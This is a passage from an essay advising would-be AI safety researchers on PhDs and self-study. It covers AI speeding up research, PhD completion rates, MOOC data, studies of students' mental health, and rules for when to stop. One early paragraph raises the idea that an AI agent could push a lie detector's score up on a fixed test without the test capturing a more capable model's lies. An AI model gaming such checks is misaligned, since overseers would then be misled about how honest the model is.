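AI may take longer to learn to choose questions. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions in mathematics or find profound new fields. Patel replies that these systems solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without this ability. He also thinks the ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because companies mainly want methods that make models better, and an AI can try many methods and measure which work.

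Some AI safety work is easier to measure than the rest. An AI agent can try a thousand ways to raise a lie detector's score on a fixed test. It is harder to check whether the test is relevant to the lies a much more capable model might tell, because there may be no score for that. People who can design relevant tests, and explain why someone should trust them, will probably remain useful for longer than people who can only improve the score.

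Suppose, as a rough illustration, that carrying out a project takes 70% of a researcher's time, choosing and interpreting it takes the other 30%, and AI makes the first part ten times as fast. The project then takes 37% as long, and the researcher spends about 81% of that time choosing and interpreting. Poor judgement matters much more as a result, because it now wastes most of the researcher's time.

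Todd expects many jobs to follow a similar pattern. Automating part of a job often raises the value of the rest, until AI can do that too. He says US radiologists earn about $500,000 a year, although AI has long been good at reading images, because they spend only about a third of their time on that work. He recommends skills that are hard for AI, such as social skills and messy practical judgement, and skills that make AI more useful, such as reviewing code it has written. Cash machines at first raised the number of bank tellers, and it took about 20 years before they were part of a system that needed fewer. The same change could happen much faster in research.

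Togelius thinks understanding is the skill that matters most, because people need it to direct AI agents. He warns of "understanding debt", which builds up when agents do so much of a project that the researcher no longer understands it. The researcher then can't make informed decisions and gives the agents worse instructions. Togelius says he has several half-finished projects that he doesn't understand well enough to write up. He advises researchers to write at least the first draft of every paper themselves, then use agents to criticise and polish it.

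In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, the Anthropic researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2025) told young scientists to account for rapid AI progress when planning their careers and research. He gave a version of the talk in June 2026. According to a Chinese report on it, Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), he no longer considered a PhD, a postdoc and then a permanent university post a safe plan. He said a single prompt to a new model might soon outdo two years of someone's work, so young researchers should choose topics that benefit as models improve. He also advised them not to let AI write their first drafts, because people think by writing.

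Isola doubts that people can learn to understand a subject much faster than before, even with AI. If becoming an expert used to take 5,000 hours, it will still take nearly that long. This suggests that experts will stay scarce, which is good for people already well into their training. It is less encouraging for a beginner who expects advanced AI soon, because AI can speed up experiments without shortening the years a beginner needs to learn to understand them.

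Togelius expects these changes to make technical PhDs more like art school, with less emphasis on craft and more on students developing their own style and taste. Advisers would have to spend more time discussing which questions to ask, so a PhD with an adviser who mainly wants someone to run experiments would lose much of its value. People studying alone would get more practice at choosing projects if AI agents let them finish ten small ones in a year instead of four.

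AI may soon match human researchers' taste. In the middle case of one of the AI Futures Project's models, AI had matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. The project inferred this from the pace of progress and didn't test it directly. *IdeaTaste*, which compared research proposals, found AI much further behind. But a student who starts in 2027 can't safely assume that taste will still be scarce in 2032.

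*In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (Chu, 2026) argues that society will need trustworthy experts even if AI can do most research tasks, because human supervisors who don't understand the latest research could not notice an AI's mistakes or overrule it. This is a strong argument for society to keep training some experts, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will employ or listen to them. Isola and Togelius also recruit PhD students, so they benefit if the degree keeps its value, just as people at AI companies benefit if their products seem powerful. Applicants can rely less on both groups' views by asking which of their own planned projects would still help someone if finished in 2028.

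## Finishing, mental health and leaving early

Someone who starts a PhD in 2027 may not finish it. They might get a better job offer, fall out with their adviser, become ill or lose interest. A person studying alone can give up more easily, because there may be nobody to notice.

### How many people finish a PhD

The most detailed American figures by field are old. *Ph.D. Completion and Attrition* (Sowell, 2008) covers about 12,000 students who started between 1992 and 1995 at universities in a Council of Graduate Schools project. After ten years, 57% had finished, 31% had left, and 12% had done neither.

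| Field | Finished within ten years |
|---|---|
| Computer science | 41% |
| Political science | 44% |
| Mathematics | 51% |
| Economics | 52% |
| Physics | 59% |
| Biology | 59% |
| Neuroscience | 65% |
| Microbiology and immunology | 69% |

Many who finished took a long time. Only 36% of all the students had a PhD after six years, and 46% after seven. The recent median of 5.7 years in computer science covers only people who finished, so it doesn't mean half of new students will have a doctorate by then.

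Leaving isn't always a failure. Computer science students who started in the early 1990s were partway through their degrees during the dot-com boom, when companies badly wanted programmers, which may partly explain why so few of them finished. Similarly, a student who leaves in 2029 to join a good AI safety team will lower their department's completion rate, even if the job is exactly what they wanted.

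Newer figures are mostly higher, but they don't show computer science separately. Inside Higher Ed reports that 30.7% of students in mathematics and the physical sciences (a group that includes computer science) who started in 1992 left within four years, compared with 24.7% of those who started in 1998. Young, Overton and colleagues (2026), in *Using program-level completion metrics to support inclusive postgraduate cultures*, estimate a completion rate of around 65% for physics at 173 American universities, using yearly totals of students and degrees instead of following individuals. By their method, a programme that loses 7% of its students every year will lose about a third of them over six years.

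The choice of university seems to matter too. *The Graduation Part II* (Denning and Turner, 2024), which covers graduate degrees of all kinds in Texas, gives average six-year graduation rates of 72% for flagship public universities and 57% for those that do less research. The overall rate in Texas rose from 58% to 68% in about a decade. At Baylor College of Medicine, 85.2% of PhD students finished within nine years, according to its *Student Achievement Data*. It is therefore worth applicants asking each department how many of its students finish, and what the others left to do.

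### What online courses can show about self-study

Nobody seems to have counted how many people complete a plan of self-study. The nearest large set of figures comes from free online courses. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) analysed 12.67 million registrations for courses that Harvard and MIT ran on edX between 2012 and May 2018. About half of those who registered never opened the course. The table shows how many of the others passed in the last of those years.

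| Learners in 2017–18 | Number | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who opened a course | 980,589 | 3.1% |
| Those who said they intended to complete it | 42,005 | 15.4% |
| Those who paid for a certificate | 46,326 | 46.0% |

People who paid made up less than 5% of these learners but about 70% of those who passed. Completion rates had not improved meaningfully in six years, despite a lot of work on the courses.

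Comparing the 3.1% with the 57% for PhDs would be misleading. A doctoral student has beaten many other applicants, usually receives a stipend and has turned down other work, whereas anyone can open an online course out of curiosity. Some people also leave a course once they have learned what they wanted. A programmer who watches three lectures on linear algebra and then returns to their project is counted as not completing it. Someone who has saved for six months of study and written a plan is probably more like the people who paid, although even they passed less than half the time.

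The figures suggest that commitment matters, but they don't show how much of it comes from paying. A fee may encourage people to continue, or it may attract those who were already determined. Similarly, Sowell found that 68% of international PhD students in mathematics and the physical sciences finished within ten years, compared with 51% of American ones. Universities may have selected the international students more strictly, or the students may have stayed because they would have lost their visas by leaving.

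Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente also point to research suggesting that advisers, tutors and other students provide the most important support. A person studying alone can get some of this support by, for example, meeting another learner every week and showing them finished work. In two large online courses, one in astronomy and one in programming, people were especially likely to drop out at the end of a chapter, and more so later in the course, so starting the next exercise before taking a break may help.

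### Surveys of PhD students' mental health

The most alarming figures come from surveys that students chose to answer. In 2018, Teresa Evans and colleagues reported that 41% of graduate students had moderate to severe anxiety and 39% had moderate to severe depression, about six times the rates in the general population. They surveyed 2,279 people, mostly PhD students, through social media and direct email, according to UT Health San Antonio's *A Mental Health Crisis Among Graduate Students*. Struggling students may have been more interested in taking part. *The challenges and mental health issues of academic trainees* mentions another criticism, that the general population sample was German, not American.

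*Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 studies of depression covering 23,469 PhD students. On average, 24% had clinically significant symptoms, but individual studies ranged from 10% to 47%. Across nine studies of anxiety, the average was 17%.

These surveys used screening questionnaires, which find depression in about twice as many people as structured clinical interviews do. Halving the 24% gives 12%, slightly less than the 13% to 15% that Satinsky and colleagues quote for major depression among young American adults. The comparison is rough, because the questionnaires asked students about the previous week or two, whereas the figures for young adults cover a year. Satinsky and colleagues still conclude that PhD students have higher rates, but their figures don't clearly show this.

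Low response rates make such surveys even harder to interpret. In *Investigating PhD students’ wellbeing and mental health*, a recent survey at the University of Pavia, 18.5% of respondents had a mood disorder in the year before the survey, but only 36.3% of students replied. If none of the others had one, the rate among all students would be under 7%. A survey taken at a single time also can't show whether students became ill because of the PhD or were already ill when they started.

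### Studies that follow students over time

Swedish health records avoid both problems because they cover nearly everyone and go back to before the PhD. *The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2024) used these records to follow 20,085 people who started a PhD between 2006 and 2017. It tracked who collected antidepressants, sedatives or similar medication each year, and compared the students with people of the same age and sex who had a master's degree in the same field but never started a PhD.

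Before the PhD, the two groups used medication at similar rates. The students' use then rose throughout the PhD. After allowing for the general rise in prescriptions, Bergvall and colleagues estimate that by the fifth year it was 39.5%, or 2.5 percentage points, higher than in the year before the PhD. Use fell after the fifth year, when many students had finished. For comparison, the sudden death of a parent raised the use of medication by 3 percentage points, but the effect had disappeared by the second year after the death.

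Students becoming more willing to see a doctor might explain part of the increase in medication they collect, but probably not all of it, because Bergvall and colleagues found that hospital admissions for mental disorders also rose. They found an increase in every field except medicine and health.

A smaller Swedish study, *PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2024), followed 3,407 Swedish-born students who started their PhDs between 2009 and 2011. In a typical year, 6.7% had a diagnosis of depression or a prescription for it, compared with 5.6% of master's graduates who did not do a PhD. The whole difference appeared after the PhD began, and it reached 2.4 percentage points in the fifth year, so the two Swedish studies disagree less than their titles suggest. "Less than previously feared" refers mainly to the surveys. Even after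 adjusting for differences in method, Keloharju and colleagues put the rate of depression at no more than 43% of the average that Satinsky and colleagues found.

In New Zealand the effect was smaller still. *A Longitudinal Study of Mental Wellbeing in Students in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Winter, Riordan and colleagues, 2021) surveyed graduates in 2011 and again in 2014. By the second survey, 269 had started a PhD and 4,230 were not studying. The two groups began with the same wellbeing, but three years later the PhD students scored about 1.3 points lower on a scale from 14 to 70, partly because the others had become happier. The second survey came too early to measure the later years of most PhDs, when the Swedish effect was largest.

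The Swedish evidence is the most convincing, and it suggests that a PhD harms some people's mental health, although far fewer than headlines about a crisis imply. It may understate the harm to American students, because Swedish universities employ most of their PhD students, give them generous parental leave and let them change supervisor after a conflict. It also relies on medical records, which miss people who never ask for help. In the American surveys that Satinsky and colleagues reviewed, only about a quarter of the PhD students who reported problems were getting treatment.

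Some students are at much higher risk than others. Among students who took no psychiatric medication in the year before their PhD, Bergvall and colleagues found that those who had taken it earlier were 2.84 times as likely to start again during the PhD as those who had never taken it. Women were 1.67 times as likely as men to start. But the same people might also be at higher risk in a job or while studying alone, so these figures don't show which route is safer for them. Gleave and colleagues advise anyone at high risk to choose their programme and adviser carefully, and to seriously consider alternatives.

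### Independent researchers

No comparable data exist on people who study or do research on their own. Gleave thinks, from what he calls anecdotal evidence, that mental health among independent researchers and at some AI safety non-profits might be as bad as in PhD programmes. He thinks people often do better in structured jobs, particularly with good managers.

His impression is plausible, because independent researchers face many of the difficulties that students in these surveys report, such as isolation, self-doubt and an uncertain career. Their pay is also less stable. Gleave compares them to entrepreneurs, who are strongly advised to find a co-founder even though they tend to be unusually self-motivated. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* warns that PhDs make many people unhappy, but it also calls independent research very risky and says most people struggle with it. But someone working alone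 doesn't depend on one professor for their income and degree, and can stop sooner.

Funders could easily collect better evidence by giving every applicant for an independent research grant a short wellbeing questionnaire, then repeating it a year later with those they funded and those they narrowly rejected. Until someone does this, assumptions about whether self-study is better or worse for mental health are a poor reason to choose or reject it.

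### Applying to keep the option open

A person who isn't sure about a PhD can spend a few days or weeks applying now and decide later. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* made this case in November 2024 to junior AI safety researchers without firm plans, who would otherwise have had to wait another year to apply. Its author had applied the year before while very unsure, got several good offers, and became keener on doing a PhD over the following months.

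Suppose that applying to eight departments takes 60 hours and gives an applicant a 30% chance of a good offer, and that an applicant who gets one has a 40% chance of still preferring it to their other options when they have to decide. Applying then has a 12% chance of changing what they do. It is worth the effort if, in those cases, the PhD is better than the alternative by the equivalent of at least 500 hours of work, or about three months. That threshold seems fairly low for a decision about five years.

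The argument is much weaker for someone who is unlikely to get an offer. If their chance is 5%, the PhD would have to be better by 3,000 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work. The University of Washington admitted 150 of about 3,000 computer science applicants (5%) for 2022–23, and rates of 10% to 20% are typical elsewhere, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). Competition has since increased. The Computing Research Association reports that between 2022 and 2025, applications to the departments it tracked rose by 88% from international students and 44% from American ones, while new enrolments cooled. Eight applications with a 10% chance each would give a 57% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent, but they are correlated because every department reads much the same letters and research record.

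Arranging reference letters is often the main obstacle to applying. Commenters on the 2024 post disagreed about how long the forms take. One cited two chatbots' estimates of 37 to 59 hours per application, while another had applied within two weeks and got an offer. But several agreed that the letters were the hardest part to arrange quickly. If three referees spend ten hours between them, the bar in the first example rises only from 500 to about 580 hours, so their time is more a reason to be considerate than a reason not to apply. One commenter suggests sending referees notes on specific things the applicant did while working with them. People who left university years ago may have nobody suitable to ask, which makes applying much harder for many self-taught applicants.

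An adviser can also lose a lot if an applicant changes their mind late. In many computer science departments, individual professors choose whom to admit to their group, and may have set aside money for that student. The professor can usually offer the place to someone else if the applicant declines in April, but it may stay empty for a year if they withdraw in September. An applicant who thinks they will probably withdraw shouldn't accept the place.

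### Leaving a PhD

Students can leave a PhD at any time, but many find it hard. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* says that many more should quit, and that they stay partly because leaving feels like failing, letting people down or taking a huge risk. Before starting, its author promised to reconsider the PhD later and to be ready to leave. When the time came, the author was unhappy and unproductive, no longer believed the work would have an impact, and left. The author says that the promise helped and that the decision turned out very well. This is one person's story, and people who regret quitting may be less likely to write about it.

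A commenter replied that someone who wants to do research should do a PhD if they can get one, because it is the easiest source of research funding for people without the degree. This is a good reason to try smaller changes before leaving. A student might be able to change adviser, take a leave of absence, or spend a term visiting another lab or working near other safety researchers.

Most people who leave do so fairly early. In Sowell's data, 14% of students had left by the end of the second year and 20% by the end of the third. The latter is about two-thirds of all those who left within ten years. If a PhD is going badly, leaving early usually makes sense because it saves the student more years. A fifth-year student who needs one more year should ask whether they would accept a one-year job that ended with a doctorate. Many would accept it, even if they regret starting the PhD.

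A student should therefore set the first review for about the end of the first year and another for the end of the second, when many American students can leave with a master's degree. They can write down questions before they start and give a copy to a friend outside the department:

- Has the adviser read plans early enough to change them?
- Has anyone outside the group found the student's research useful?
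- Is the student's health clearly worse than before the PhD?
- Would they accept the remaining years if someone offered them today?

If several answers are bad and a change of adviser or project wouldn't fix them, the student should start looking for another job. A student who becomes ill shouldn't wait for a review date. The 2024 post warns that dropping out may upset an adviser and harm the wider AI safety community, presumably because a professor who loses one safety student without warning may be reluctant to take another. Spending a few weeks finishing a paper or handing over code can prevent much of this.

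### A stopping rule for self-study

Carey's suggestion to reconsider after about three months of replications is one stopping rule for people who study alone. A fuller rule would set a date to stop and require a piece of work for outsiders to judge. Someone with savings for ten months could study full-time for six and keep four months' savings for a job search. By the end of the fourth month, they should publish a replication or a small original project, with code that a stranger can run. They then have two months to show it to people with no personal reason to praise it.

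Evidence that full-time self-study is working could include an interview for a research job, a place on a fellowship, an offer of regular mentoring, or a researcher using the person's code. Friends' praise and hours studied don't count. If the person has no such evidence after six months, they should stop studying full-time and look for paid work, ideally in programming or another job that builds useful skills.

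They shouldn't stop because of a single rejection, since competitive programmes turn away many good people. Someone with a 20% chance at each of five programmes would have about a one-in-three chance of being rejected by all of them, even if the decisions were independent. The rule should therefore count signs of progress, such as reaching a final interview, as well as offers. An extension of a month or two can be reasonable if a specific decision is due by then, but not just because they "need to learn a bit more", which will always be true.

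People who stop studying full-time can still pursue AI safety. They can keep working on one project for a few hours a week, apply again when they have something new to show, and save part of their salary for another attempt.
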